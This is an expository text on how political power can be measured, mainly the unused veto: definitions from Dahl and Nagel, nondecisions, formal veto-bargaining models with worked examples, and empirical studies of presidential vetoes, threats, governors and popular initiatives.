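When a legislature drops nine out of ten bills the president dislikes before the president has done anything, Dahl's formula gives the president no power, because open threats would have made no difference. To apply Nagel's definition instead, an observer could compare those bills with similar ones that the president does not mind. If the legislature drops only one in ten of those similar bills, the president's dislike raises the chance that a bill is dropped from 0.1 to 0.9. The difference of 0.8 measures the president's power, provided that the dislike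 causes it.

That condition is hard to meet. The president and the legislature may both be following the voters, in which case the legislature would have dropped the unpopular bills under any president. A president may also come to like whatever the legislature is likely to pass, which makes the preference an effect of the outcome. An observer would want to see what happens when a president's preferences change for an unrelated reason, such as an election decided on other issues, while the legislature stays the same.

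Nagel's definition also includes some things that few people would call power. If a host leaves meat out of a dinner because one guest is a vegetarian, the guest's preference has caused the outcome, even though the guest threatened nobody and the host may have been glad to do it. Bachrach and Baratz would not call this power, since they require a conflict between the parties and the threat of a sanction. Nagel's definition also excludes the case of a minister who drops a bill because she has misread the president, since the outcome was caused by her mistaken belief about his preferences and not by the preferences themselves. This exclusion seems right for studying vetoes, because it separates the president's influence from that of a rumour about him.

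Another way to avoid the problem is to ignore preferences and behaviour and look only at the rules. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power, Dahl's among them, and found at least four different meanings. One of the five, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, applies to bodies that decide by voting. It takes every possible order in which the members could vote, and counts how often each member casts the vote that completes a winning side:

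P = m / n!

Here n is the number of members, n! is the number of orders in which they could vote, and m is the number of orders in which the member's vote is decisive. Three members who decide by simple majority each have one third of the power. If the chair gets a veto, a proposal needs her vote and one other. Her vote is then decisive in four of the six orders, which gives her two thirds of the power, and the other two members have one sixth each.

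The chair's score doubles before anyone votes, so this measure is not subject to the exercise fallacy. But her score stays at two thirds whether her colleagues clear every draft with her or have forgotten that she has a veto, because it measures what the rules make possible, not whether anyone anticipates her reaction.

### Proposals that nobody makes

A minister who expects trouble may delete a clause from a bill, but if she expects enough trouble, she may not introduce the bill at all, and then there is not even a weakened version to examine. Bachrach and Baratz use "nondecision-making" for the ways a community's dominant values, accepted rules or existing distribution of power can keep grievances from becoming issues that call for a decision. They distinguish this from deciding not to act, because a council that votes against a new school has at least considered it.

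Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small American town they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances. But they knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town settled all its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves, so they kept quiet. That was a decision, but nobody else made one about their grievances, so a researcher who studied only the town's decisions would have found no sign of a conflict.

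The idea of nondecisions is broader than the rule of anticipated reactions. The Springdale administrators knew what they wanted and expected that asking for it would go badly, which fits Friedrich's rule. But Bachrach and Baratz also include the manipulation of a community's values and myths, which could stop people from thinking of a complaint, and so from anticipating any reaction to it.

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to study a nondecision with evidence. To find out why some American cities dealt with dirty air much later than others, Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both badly polluted. East Chicago acted to clean up its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had one dominant employer, U.S. Steel, which had founded the city.

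Lukes, who admires the study, reports that U.S. Steel kept air pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for years while doing almost nothing. Its executives agreed with the campaigners who approached them that air pollution was terrible, but took no position on what to do about it. One campaigner thought afterwards that an open fight might have achieved something. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up, and that it also shaped the law that Gary finally passed. Using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, he then found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

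The comparison with East Chicago is the best part of the design because it shows that a steel city in the same state could act against pollution in 1949, so Gary's inaction needs an explanation. But the cities differed in party organisation as well as in their number of steel companies. Gary had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked, and Crenson himself thought that strong parties discouraged the issue. Comparing two cities cannot show how much each difference contributed to the delay. The larger comparison helps, though cities where industry has a reputation for power may also depend on it more for jobs.

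Dependence on jobs raises a problem for this interpretation, because two different fears could have kept people in Gary quiet. If they feared that U.S. Steel would punish the city by investing elsewhere, they were anticipating a reaction, which is evidence of the company's power in Friedrich's sense. If they thought that cleaner furnaces would make steel more expensive and eliminate some of their jobs, they were anticipating a consequence that didn't depend on anyone at the company wanting to punish them. Their silence would then show only that cleaner air involved an economic tradeoff.

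### The critics and the reply

Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, who had both worked with Dahl on his study of New Haven, thought that nobody could test claims of this kind. Polsby asked how a researcher should choose among all the things that do not happen in a city. No city takes up more than a few of the issues it could. A researcher who picks an issue that was left alone, and says that power kept it off the agenda, may only be reporting what he thinks the city should have cared about. The steelworkers of Gary, for example, may have known that the air was bad and preferred to protect their wages.

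Wolfinger, in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), concentrated on the practical difficulties of showing that people kept quiet because they expected a powerful group to react. A researcher has to show that they had a grievance and would otherwise have acted on it, and then rule out the ordinary reasons for doing nothing, such as lack of interest or time. Most people take little part in local politics even when nobody is stopping them.

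Bachrach and Baratz had foreseen part of this objection. They agreed that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that researchers can observe the grievance and the values and procedures that keep it from being raised. They answered the complaint that their method requires mind-reading by arguing that courts infer intentions from behaviour every day. They admitted that their approach was less workable than Dahl's. As criticism continued, they later studied the politics of Baltimore's anti-poverty programme, hoping to show that the concept could be used in research.

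Crenson's comparison also answers part of Polsby's objection. Crenson did not have to rely on his own priorities to say that Gary might have acted, because the city next door had. Lukes adds that people would generally rather not be poisoned, even if they never say so, as long as pollution control does not mean unemployment. His real disagreement with Polsby is over that condition. If cleaning the air would have eliminated many jobs, the silence in Gary could have been a reasonable choice, and the main question becomes what the company would have done and what the residents believed it would do.

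The objection is strongest against the claim that power kept people from having a grievance at all, since they may never have thought about it. It is much weaker against anticipated reactions, because someone has to think about the reaction beforehand. The school administrators of Springdale could tell researchers what they had decided not to say. The British officials who discussed the public's likely reaction almost every day could have left minutes and drafts. An earlier draft of Gary's pollution law with a note about what U.S. Steel would accept would support Crenson's explanation. Private papers in which the city's politicians discussed pollution for years without ever mentioning the company would count against it.

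## How a veto can change decisions without being cast

Researchers seldom find documents that revealing, but they can also study anticipation by assuming what everyone wants and knows, then working out what each person would do with and without a veto. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) does this for public spending that voters have to approve. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law determines what the district spends.

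Political scientists call this the agenda-setter model. It applies whenever a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to someone who holds a veto. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) applies it mainly to American presidents. A hypothetical legislature and president can show how it works.

### One offer and no secrets

In a simple model, the possible policies are points on a line from 0 to 100. The present policy, or status quo, is at 20. The president's ideal policy is at 40 and the legislature's is at 80, and each cares only about how far the final policy is from its own ideal. The legislature passes one bill, which the president signs or vetoes. After a veto, the policy stays at 20.

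Solving the model starts with the president's decision. The status quo is 20 points below her ideal of 40, so she will sign any bill from 20 to 60. (At exactly 60 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she signs.) More generally, if the status quo is s and her ideal h lies above it, she accepts anything from s to 2h − s. The legislature knows this and passes a bill at 60, the closest it can get to 80. Without the veto it would have passed 80, so the veto has moved the policy by 20 points without being cast.

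The president ends up 20 points from her ideal, exactly as far as she was under the status quo, while the legislature goes from 60 points away from its own ideal to 20. Her veto power kept the policy from moving to 80, but the legislature got all the gains from the change.

If the president's ideal is instead 50 and everything else stays the same, she accepts anything from 20 to 80. The legislature therefore passes 80, as it would if she had no veto. The veto has no effect, and the number of vetoes is still zero. The table adds two presidents who want less change.

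| President's ideal | Bills she accepts | Bill the legislature passes | Final policy | Effect of the veto | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 20 | none | 20 | 60 points | 0 |
| 30 | 20 to 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 points | 0 |
| 40 | 20 to 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 points | 0 |
| 50 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 80 | none | 0 |

The veto has its largest effect in the top row, where there is no bill to examine. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the extent of veto power from how often presidents use it. A prediction of no vetoes follows directly from the assumption that the legislature knows what the president wants, though Cameron and McCarty grant that it may seem absurd.

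The effect also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the status quo were 0 instead of 20, the president whose ideal is 40 would accept anything up to 80, and her veto would be useless. Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that a worse status quo gives the proposer a stronger threat. In Oregon, school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit based on the district's 1916 budget, and in many districts that limit was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, those districts would end up with larger school budgets, because their voters had to choose between a generous budget and no budget. They also doubted a proposal of the time to save money by making federal agencies justify their spending from zero every few years, because it could have let agencies threaten Congress with the loss of a whole programme.

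A veto is weaker if others can reverse it. The American Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the legislator whose vote would complete the two thirds has an ideal of 45, she prefers anything up to 70 to the status quo. Congress can therefore pass 70, and the president's veto moves the policy by 10 points instead of 20.

Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that the president cannot do better by refusing 60 and waiting for a second offer when both sides know each other's preferences. The legislature knows that she would accept 60 in the last round, so it has no reason to offer less in an earlier round.

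### When the proposer has to guess

Presidents do veto bills, so at least one of the assumptions that rule out vetoes must be wrong. In *Models of Veto Bargaining*, a chapter of his book *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron drops the assumption that the legislature knows what the president will accept.

Keep the status quo at 20 and the legislature's ideal at 80. The president's ideal is 40 with probability 0.75. Otherwise it is 30, and she accepts nothing above 40. The legislature can play safe with a bill at 40, which either president would sign, or gamble on 60, which only the more moderate one would sign. The safe bill leaves it 40 points from its ideal. The gamble leaves it 20 points away if she signs and 60 if she vetoes:

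0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30

Since 30 is less than 40, the legislature gambles, and the president vetoes 25% of its bills.

If the chance that she is the moderate president falls to 0.4, gambling leaves the final policy an expected 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44 points from what the legislature wants. The legislature now prefers the safe bill at 40, which is 40 points away, so the vetoes stop even though the president's influence has grown. When the legislature gambled, the final policy was 60 three times in four and 20 otherwise, so it averaged 50, which is 30 points below what the legislature would have passed if the president had no veto. With the safe bill, the final policy is always 40 points below that level.

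Cameron and McCarty give the general condition. Let m be the moderate president's ideal, e the tougher one's and s the status quo. The legislature gambles if the chance of facing the tougher president is less than

(m − e) / (m − s)

With these numbers the threshold is 10/20, or one half.

| Chance that the president is the tougher one | Bill | Share of bills she vetoes | Average final policy | Average effect of the veto |
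|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0% | 60 | 20 points |
| 25% | 60 | 25% | 50 | 30 points |
| 45% | 60 | 45% | 42 | 38 points |
| 60% | 40 | 0% | 40 | 40 points |
| 100% | 40 | 0% | 40 | 40 points |

Below the threshold, vetoes and influence rise together, so the number of vetoes carries some information. But that number is zero both in the first row, where the veto has the least effect, and in the last, where it has the most, so an observer who saw no vetoes could not tell the two cases apart.

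In this model, the frequency of vetoes depends on how often the proposer misjudges the holder or loses a sensible bet whose odds it knew, not on the holder's power. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* gives a similar explanation for real vetoes. Either Congress somewhat miscalculates what the president will accept, or both sides gamble on whether Congress can find the two-thirds majority needed for an override. Grímsson's refusal to sign the media law came as a shock, so it looks like the result of a miscalculation.

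Uncertainty produces vetoes only if the two sides also disagree enough. If the legislature's ideal were 50, a successful gamble on that ideal would gain it only 10 points over passing 40, so it would gamble only if the chance of facing the tougher president was below one third. If its ideal were 40 or less, it would gain nothing by gambling.

### Reputations and threats

A president whose ideal policy is 40 gets 60 if the legislature knows her ideal, but gets exactly 40 if it thinks she is probably the tougher type. She therefore benefits from seeming tougher than she is.

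One way to do that is to veto a bill she likes. Suppose the legislature passes a bill at 55, which she prefers to the status quo. A veto would convince the legislature that her ideal is 30, and it would then have an even chance of finding time for a second bill, at 40. Signing would leave policy 15 points from her actual ideal, while a veto would leave it an average of 10 points away (zero with a second bill, 20 without), so she vetoes. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. An observer would naturally but wrongly infer that she preferred the status quo to the bill.

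A legislature that expects a president to veto bills to build a tough reputation may make concessions before she vetoes any. McCarty's model of bargaining over several bills predicts a honeymoon, in which the legislature is most accommodating early in her term, when she has the most to gain from that reputation. Her veto could therefore have its greatest effect in her first year, even if she rarely uses it then.

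Threatening a veto is easier than casting one, so it is puzzling that a proposer would believe the threat. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, analysed a game in which the veto holder speaks first, the proposer then makes an offer, and the holder accepts or vetoes it. The holder cannot credibly announce her ideal policy, because a president whose ideal is 40 would claim it was 30 to get a better offer. But she can convey cruder information about whether she would be content with the proposer's favourite policy.

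To see how, suppose there is a third possible president, whose ideal is 75. The probabilities are now 0.5 for 75, 0.2 for 40 and 0.3 for 30. If the president has to stay silent, the legislature does best to pass a bill at 80, which the president vetoes half the time. The expected distance from the legislature's ideal is then 30 points, compared with 32 for a bill at 60 and 40 for a bill at 40.

If the president can speak, one at 75 keeps quiet, because a threat would get her a bill at 40 and she much prefers 80. Presidents at 40 and 30 threaten a veto. Because only they do, the legislature can infer from a threat that it faces one of them, with a 0.4 chance that it is the one at 40. At those odds the legislature prefers the safe bill, so it passes 40 and the president signs. Vetoes fall from half of all bills to none. The legislature's expected distance from its ideal drops from 30 to 20,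 the president at 40 gets exactly what she wants, and the other two are no worse off.

Some threats are bluffs. A president with an ideal of 55 would sign 80, since it is 25 points away and the status quo is 35 points away. But she prefers 40, which is only 15 points away, so she threatens a veto too. This works as long as no more than one in six of the presidents who make threats are like her. Above that share, the legislature would answer a threat with 60 instead of 40, and a president at 30 would veto it.

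*Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* distinguishes threats meant to persuade Congress to pass a different bill from threats meant to stop a bill altogether. The president at 10 could make only the second kind, since no change the legislature wants would suit her.

### Vetoes for an audience

Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, describe a Congress that knows exactly what the president will accept and deliberately sends a bill that will be vetoed. Voters are unsure of the president's views, and Congress hopes that vetoing a popular bill will make the president look extreme to them. According to Cameron, the usual example is the family leave bill that George H. W. Bush vetoed.

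Provoking a veto this way sets back Congress's own policy goals. With the president's ideal at 40 and the status quo at 20, both sides would prefer a bill at 50 to no bill, and Congress could get as much as 60. If Congress instead sends a bill at its own ideal of 80 and the president vetoes it, policy stays 60 points from that ideal instead of 20. Congress gains only if the damage to the president is worth more to it than those 40 points. Cameron and McCarty therefore expect such vetoes on issues that matter less to Congress than to the president. They also expect them when voters think the president is moderate, because a veto can then damage that good reputation.

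These vetoes are an exception to the rule that vetoes come from misjudgement, since Congress correctly predicted the president's reaction. But they measure power no better than other vetoes do. Congress knows how the president will react and uses that knowledge against the president, which is roughly the reverse of what Friedrich had in mind.

A veto also gives its holder less influence if using it makes her less popular. Groseclose and McCarty estimate that vetoing a major bill lowers approval by about two percentage points. If a president at 40 on the policy line dislikes losing approval as much as a policy shift 10 points further from her ideal, a veto leaves her as badly off as a policy 30 points away would, so she accepts anything up to 70. If she dislikes it as much as a 20-point shift, she accepts 80 and her veto has no effect, although the constitution has not changed and there are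 still no vetoes.

### Mueller's gunman

In the simplest version of the model, everyone knows what the president will do. An argument by the economist Dennis Mueller implies that she then has no real power. His example, in *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations*, is a gunman who demands a man's wallet. If the victim knows that the gunman will never shoot, or that he will shoot regardless, the gunman has no power to command him. This much seems right, because a threat can change what someone does only if the outcome depends on their response.

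Mueller then considers a gunman who is certain to shoot if he does not get the wallet and certain not to if he does. Mueller thinks this gunman still has no real power, because the victim chooses whether to live without his wallet or die with it, and the gunman just carries out a programme. On this view, a gunman has power over his victim only if the victim is unsure what he will do.

The victim has a choice, but he had a better one before the gunman arrived, when he could keep both his wallet and his life. Similarly, the legislature chooses between 60 and 20 because the president's veto power has ruled out 80. The president also has power under Nagel's definition, which treats power as a causal relation between preferences and outcomes. If her ideal is 40, the policy is 60, and if her ideal is 30, the policy is 40, even with no uncertainty.

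Certainty can even increase her power. Suppose the president, whose ideal policy is 40, publicly promises to veto everything above it, and breaking the promise would lose her more than 20 points with the voters. She would now rather veto even a bill at 41 than sign it. The legislature has to choose between 40 and 20, so it passes 40, and she gets her ideal policy instead of 60. If Mueller were right, making her threat certain would have taken away whatever power she had.

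This is the logic of a commitment model by Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann tested it against Matthews's model in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*. Cameron and McCarty report that the evidence strongly supports Matthews's model, so real presidents may seldom manage to commit themselves in this way. The example still counts against Mueller, because his claim was about what power is, not how often presidents have it.

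Part of Mueller's argument still holds. Uncertainty can be a source of power, as it is for the president at 40 whom the legislature mistakes for a tougher one. Mueller also sets aside "procedural" power, which comes from the rules. A veto is a power of this kind, so his disagreement with the veto theorists is partly about words. And if the gunman really were a programmed robot, it would be odd to call the robot powerful. A law that automatically cancelled every bill above 60 would constrain the legislature just as the president does, but the power would belong to whoever wrote the law. A president whose decision everyone can predict differs from that law because she could still decide otherwise.

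### What the model takes for granted

All these results assume a strategic proposer, one that predicts the holder's response and chooses its offer accordingly. If a proposer passed 80 every time, the president at 40 would veto it every time. The policy would still stay at 20, but only because she kept using her veto.

The veto holder also has to pay attention. The president in the model reads every bill, knows how far it is from her ideal and vetoes it whenever that is better for her. If the legislature thought she might sign a bill at 80 without reading it, it would have a reason to propose one.

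The model also assumes that both sides know the status quo, meaning what will happen after a refusal. If the legislature thinks a refusal leaves the policy at 0 but the president thinks it leaves it at 20, the legislature will pass 80, expecting her to sign. She will veto it, even though neither side has misread the other's wishes.

In Iceland a refusal leads to a referendum, so the outcome depends on the voters. With the same numbers and a president at 40, the majority can pass 60, which she will sign, and end up 20 points from its ideal. If it passes 80 instead, she refuses, and the majority's expected distance from its ideal is 60 × (1 − r), where r is the chance that the voters approve the bill. That is less than 20 if r is more than two thirds, so a majority that is confident that the voters will approve can ignore the president.

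By the same arithmetic, a majority should never withdraw a bill the president has refused, because withdrawing it guarantees the status quo, while a referendum offers at least some chance of 80. But the Althingi's majority withdrew the media law in 2004, so it must have cared about something besides the policy, such as the damage from losing a referendum.

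## What studies of unused vetoes have found

Every American president has had a veto, so nobody can compare the bills Congress sends to presidents with and without one. Cameron regards this lack of variation as the main obstacle to measuring how much the veto changes legislation. Researchers have worked around it by comparing bills for which a veto would have different consequences, bills that presidents did and did not threaten, and American states that give different powers to their governors and voters.

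### How often presidents refuse bills

American presidents cast 2,597 vetoes between 1789 and the start of Donald Trump's second term, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*. Most blocked nothing important. Grover Cleveland cast 304 in his first term, mainly against bills that gave veterans' benefits to individuals who did not qualify. The total counts major and minor vetoes equally. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important American labour laws of the century. A week later he vetoed a bill for the relief of the guardian of a boy named Hunter Hoagland. Congress overrode the first veto within three days but did not override the second.

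Presidents cast 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, rejecting about 2% of the bills that Congress passed. Cameron sorted the bills by importance, using coverage in newspapers and in a yearly record of Congress. Under divided government, when the other party controls Congress, presidents vetoed as many as 20% of very important bills. Congress tried to override about half of the vetoes it was allowed to override, and about 45% of those attempts succeeded.

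The 20% veto rate for important bills fits the idea that vetoes come from misjudgements and gambles, since both should be more common when the two sides disagree about something that matters. It does not measure how much the possibility of a veto changed the other 80%.

Since 1950, presidents have vetoed an average of about 3.5 public bills per two-year Congress under unified government and just over 12 under divided government, counting only vetoes that Congress could have overridden. Cameron also found that the number of vetoes rises with the size of the opposition party. An opposition with barely half the seats in the House of Representatives faces about 7.5 vetoes, and each further percentage point of seats adds about one. This does not quite fit the agenda-setter model, which focuses on the distance between the two sides' preferred policies. Cameron reports that measures of that distance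 predict the number of vetoes very poorly, though he does not show the analysis. The model could still be right about individual bills, because the total also depends on which bills Congress chooses to take up. Cameron had only 32 postwar Congresses to compare when he wrote, so any pattern in the totals is tentative.

John Gilmour, a political scientist at the College of William & Mary, doubts that misjudgement explains most vetoes. If it did, people should have been unsure whether the president would veto a bill when Congress passed it. Gilmour looked at how certain each veto seemed at the time and concluded that Congress more often passed bills it knew the president would refuse, to show the public where each side stood. The loss of approval that Groseclose and McCarty found after major vetoes gives this some support because, as Cameron notes, it appeared only under divided government in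 their data for 1956 to 1992. But Congress may also pass a bill it knows the president will veto because it hopes to override the veto.

If Gilmour is right, many vetoes happened even though Congress had anticipated them perfectly. By contrast, AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado* (2026) reports that the first two vetoes of Trump's second term surprised the bills' sponsors, and that the White House had not threatened to veto either bill. One bill would have helped pay for a water pipeline in Colorado. Its sponsor, Lauren Boebert, was a Republican ally of Trump's who had broken with him over the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The other would have benefited a Native American tribe that had sued his administration over an immigration detention centre. Trump said he vetoed the pipeline bill because of the project's cost, but AP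 notes that both vetoes had the effect of punishing people who had opposed him on other matters.

Boebert could hardly have avoided such a veto by redrafting her bill. If members of Congress conclude that the president will veto their local projects when they oppose him on other issues, the veto may influence how they behave on issues unrelated to the bills he vetoes. A study that compares the text of bills with the president's wishes would miss this influence.

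### Spending bills

Congress's annual spending bills offer a better test, because the model predicts that the veto will help a president in some cases and be useless in others. *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (Kiewiet and McCubbins, 1988) starts with what happens when Congress and the president fail to agree on an agency's budget. In theory the agency's money runs out, but in practice Congress passes a stopgap law, which for over a century had usually let the agency keep spending at last year's rate or the rate in the new bill, whichever was lower.

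Suppose an agency received $100 million last year, Congress wants to give it $110 million, and a veto would return it to $100 million. A president who wants $130 million would sign the $110 million bill, so Congress can ignore his preference. A president who wants $102 million would veto that bill because he prefers $100 million, but he would accept anything up to $104 million. Congress therefore passes $104 million unless it has the votes to override him, and spending is $6 million lower even though he never used the veto. The power to veto can help a president lower spending in this way, but not raise it.

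Kiewiet and McCubbins tested this by comparing presidents' budget requests for 43 federal agencies with what Congress finally approved for fiscal years 1948 to 1979, using 1,230 observations, one per agency per year. They divided each figure by the agency's previous year's budget, took logarithms, and estimated how much the final budget changed with the request. When the president had asked for no more than Congress approved, the coefficient was 1.01, so a 10% higher request went with a budget about 10% higher. When he had asked for more, the coefficient was 0.46, so a 10% higher request went with a budget only about 4.5% higher.

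A second result is harder to explain without the veto. If the president has leverage only when he wants to spend less, Congress's own wishes should count for more when he wants to spend more, and they did. In those cases, a 10-point rise in the Democrats' share of seats on the House committee that writes spending bills added about 2% to an agency's budget, and an election year added about 3%. Neither made a measurable difference when the president wanted to spend less.

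The strict model, however, implies that a president who wants more money has no influence. The second coefficient should therefore have been zero, but at 0.46 it was well above zero. Kiewiet and McCubbins suggest that presidents have other means of persuasion and that Congress bundles many agencies into one bill, which leaves room for trades. Presidents and Congress may also respond to the same needs. If a flood damages a dam, the president will request more for repairs and Congress will approve more, regardless of the veto. That would raise both coefficients, so the gap between them is better evidence of the veto's effect than either number alone.

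The study also has technical weaknesses. Whether a case counted as favourable to the president depended on the final budget, which was also the outcome Kiewiet and McCubbins were trying to explain. They therefore estimated the probability that each case was favourable from other information, such as the president's party. They also replaced the actual requests with predicted ones to avoid confusing cause and effect, but the predictions correlated with the real figures at only about 0.4. A simpler method gave much the same results.

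They also had to assume that presidents asked for what they wanted. But in their model, presidents who want to spend less have a reason to request even less than they want. The researchers answer that Congress would learn to see through the exaggeration and that voters would dislike it, which is plausible but hard to check.

The record of actual vetoes is consistent with this. Presidents vetoed 18 spending bills between 1948 and 1979, and never because a bill spent too little. Jimmy Carter came closest in 1978, when he vetoed a public works bill that was smaller than his request, but he objected that it would start dozens of wasteful projects and cost more in the long run.

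Ronald Reagan's first years in office, which came after the period of the study, illustrate both sides of the argument. He had considerable success in restraining domestic programmes. The veto did not help him on defence, where he wanted more than Congress did. Congress granted almost all of the 26% increase he sought for 1982, but when he asked for 17% for 1986, it approved 1%.

The asymmetry comes from the low level of spending that follows a refusal, not from the veto itself. With farm price supports, the veto gives leverage to a president who wants to spend more. If Congress and the president cannot agree on a new law, price supports return to levels set in 1938, which are much higher than the current ones.

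### Threats

George W. Bush and Barack Obama each vetoed only 12 bills in eight years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations*. Threats are far more common. By early November 2016, Obama had threatened to veto 59 bills in that year's session alone, Hassell and Kernell (2016) report in *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills*.

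Since 1985, presidents have made many veto threats in formal notices called Statements of Administration Policy. In *Veto Rhetoric*, Kernell describes these threats as counter-offers because each proposes changes that would allow the president to sign the bill. Researchers can therefore see which provisions the president objected to and check whether they survived.

Hassell and Kernell studied 989 riders, which are provisions that members of Congress attach to annual spending bills to restrict how agencies use their money or to pass unrelated measures. Presidents threatened vetoes over about a quarter of them. After allowing for other differences between the riders, Hassell and Kernell estimated that a threat raised the chance of Congress removing a rider before the bill's final passage from 18% to 58%.

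Presidential veto threats also occurred under unified government. Bush made veto threats against 40 riders in 2003 and 2004, when his party controlled both chambers and he hardly used the veto. Bill Clinton threatened no riders in 1993 and 1994, when his party also controlled both chambers.

Part of the 40-point effect may come from the filibuster rather than the veto. A filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to let debate end. Hassell and Kernell found that veto threats had little or no effect in the House. In the Senate, threats made filibusters more likely and made the chamber more likely to fail to pass its own version of the bill, which left the rider to later negotiations. In their account, the president's allies in Congress learn from a threat which provisions are worth fighting over, and the Senate's rules give them the means to fight.

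The filibuster can also reduce the number of vetoes. In 2007 and 2008, Republican senators filibustered many bills that Bush would presumably have vetoed. Cameron suggests that they may have wanted to spare an unpopular president further damage or to take credit for defeating the bills. Bush's veto went unused because his allies blocked the bills first, not because Democrats had toned them down.

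Selection may also bias the 58% figure, because presidents choose which riders to threaten. The figure exaggerates the effect of a threat if they pick riders that Congress would have dropped anyway, and understates it if they pick those the majority cares about most. Hassell and Kernell's controls can account for differences they could measure, but probably not for everything the White House knew about a rider's prospects.

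*Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, which Kernell wrote with Scott Guenther, extends the analysis to authorization bills, which set up or change government programmes. Presidents threatened 844 of these bills between 1985 and 2016, and more than three quarters never reached the president's desk. The threats can't explain all of those failures, because 58% of unthreatened bills that had passed one chamber also failed. Guenther and Kernell focused on the 186 threatened bills that reached the president. By then, Congress had removed about half of the provisions he had objected to, a much larger share than for comparable provisions he had not threatened.

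That figure covers only bills on which the two sides had come close enough for Congress to finish its work. The 186 bills exclude any that died because neither side would give way, so Congress could give up a smaller share of provisions in a typical dispute.

Actual vetoes also seem to win concessions. Cameron compared vetoed bills with the revised versions that Congress later passed. He could not observe a bill's position directly, so he inferred it from votes. Suppose the status quo is 20 on a policy scale and a bill would move policy to 60. Legislators vote for the bill if their ideal policy is above the midpoint, 40, because they are then closer to the bill than to the status quo. If Congress then passes a new version at 40, the dividing line falls to 30. A shift in the line towards the president's side therefore suggests that the bill has moved that way too. Cameron found that such shifts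 were common and apparently substantial.

All these studies look at what Congress did after the president objected, so they don't measure what a committee leaves out because it expects an objection. If Congress had already dropped the riders a president hated most, the riders left for the president to threaten with a veto would be those Congress was most willing to fight for, and the measured effect of threats would be smaller than the full effect of the veto. Cameron thinks the effect of anticipated objections may well be the larger one, but he says there is no generally accepted way to measure the ideological content of a bill that was never vetoed.

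### Governors

Unlike the fixed federal requirement, the share of legislators needed to override a veto varies among American states. The agenda-setter model implies that a veto should give a governor more influence where an override is harder. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (2016) compares governors' budget requests with what legislatures enacted for the fiscal years 1987 to 2011. Legislatures gave governors more of what they had asked for in states that required a larger majority for an override, particularly when the governor and the legislature wanted very different budgets.

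This comes closer to testing the power itself than any study of presidents can, because states differ in how strong the veto is and not just in how often it is used. The result also agrees with the spending study, although the two cover different governments and periods. The main doubt is that states did not adopt their rules at random. A state with a tradition of strong governors may have both a demanding override rule and a legislature used to following the governor's budget. Comparing budgets before and after a state changed its rule would be more convincing, if enough states had done so.

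### Voters as holders of the power

Twenty-three American states allow popular initiatives, in which citizens collect signatures to put a proposed law on the ballot and the law passes if enough voters approve it. In these states, voters are the holder and the legislature is the proposer, because a law that displeases enough people may provoke a vote to replace it. Some states don't allow initiatives, so researchers can compare legislatures that face this threat with legislatures that don't.

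Gerber (1996), in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives*, predicted that laws in initiative states would be closer to the preferences of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. She tested this on the death penalty and on whether a teenager needs a parent's consent for an abortion. On both, initiative states' laws matched voters' opinions more closely than other states' laws did.

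The threat of an initiative can leave a legislature some distance from what voters want. In an earlier working paper, *Are Legislators Afraid of Initiatives?* (1993), Gerber argued that this distance depends on how much an initiative costs. Suppose the voters' preferred policy is at 40, the legislature's is at 80, and a campaign is worth its cost to the organisers only if it moves policy more than 15 points closer to what they want. The legislature can then pass 55 without provoking an initiative. If a state makes it harder to collect signatures and the added cost raises that threshold to 30 points, the legislature can pass 70. There is no initiative in either case, but voters have much less influence in the second.

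Lascher, Hagen and Rochlin disputed the effect in the same year. According to old student notes on Wikisum (*Gun behind the door*), they scored each state on how liberal or conservative its people were, and concluded that policy in general was no more responsive to opinion in initiative states than in other states.

The two findings can be reconciled. Gerber studied two issues that are easy to understand and that people feel strongly about. The threat of an initiative is more believable on such issues than on, say, the rules for insuring small businesses. The initiative could therefore affect some laws without changing the average.

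Responsiveness is also hard to measure. Suppose voters in a conservative state want a policy at 30 and voters in a liberal state want it at 70. Without initiatives, party activists push the policies out to 10 and 90. With initiatives, the policies match what voters want. A researcher who measures how steeply policy rises with opinion will find a rise of 2 points per point of opinion without initiatives and only 1 point with them. By that measure, initiatives have made policy less responsive, even though the median voter in each state is better off. Measuring how close policy is to opinion avoids this problem but requires putting both on the same scale, which is feasible for a yes-or-no question such as the death penalty and much harder for a state's policy as a whole.

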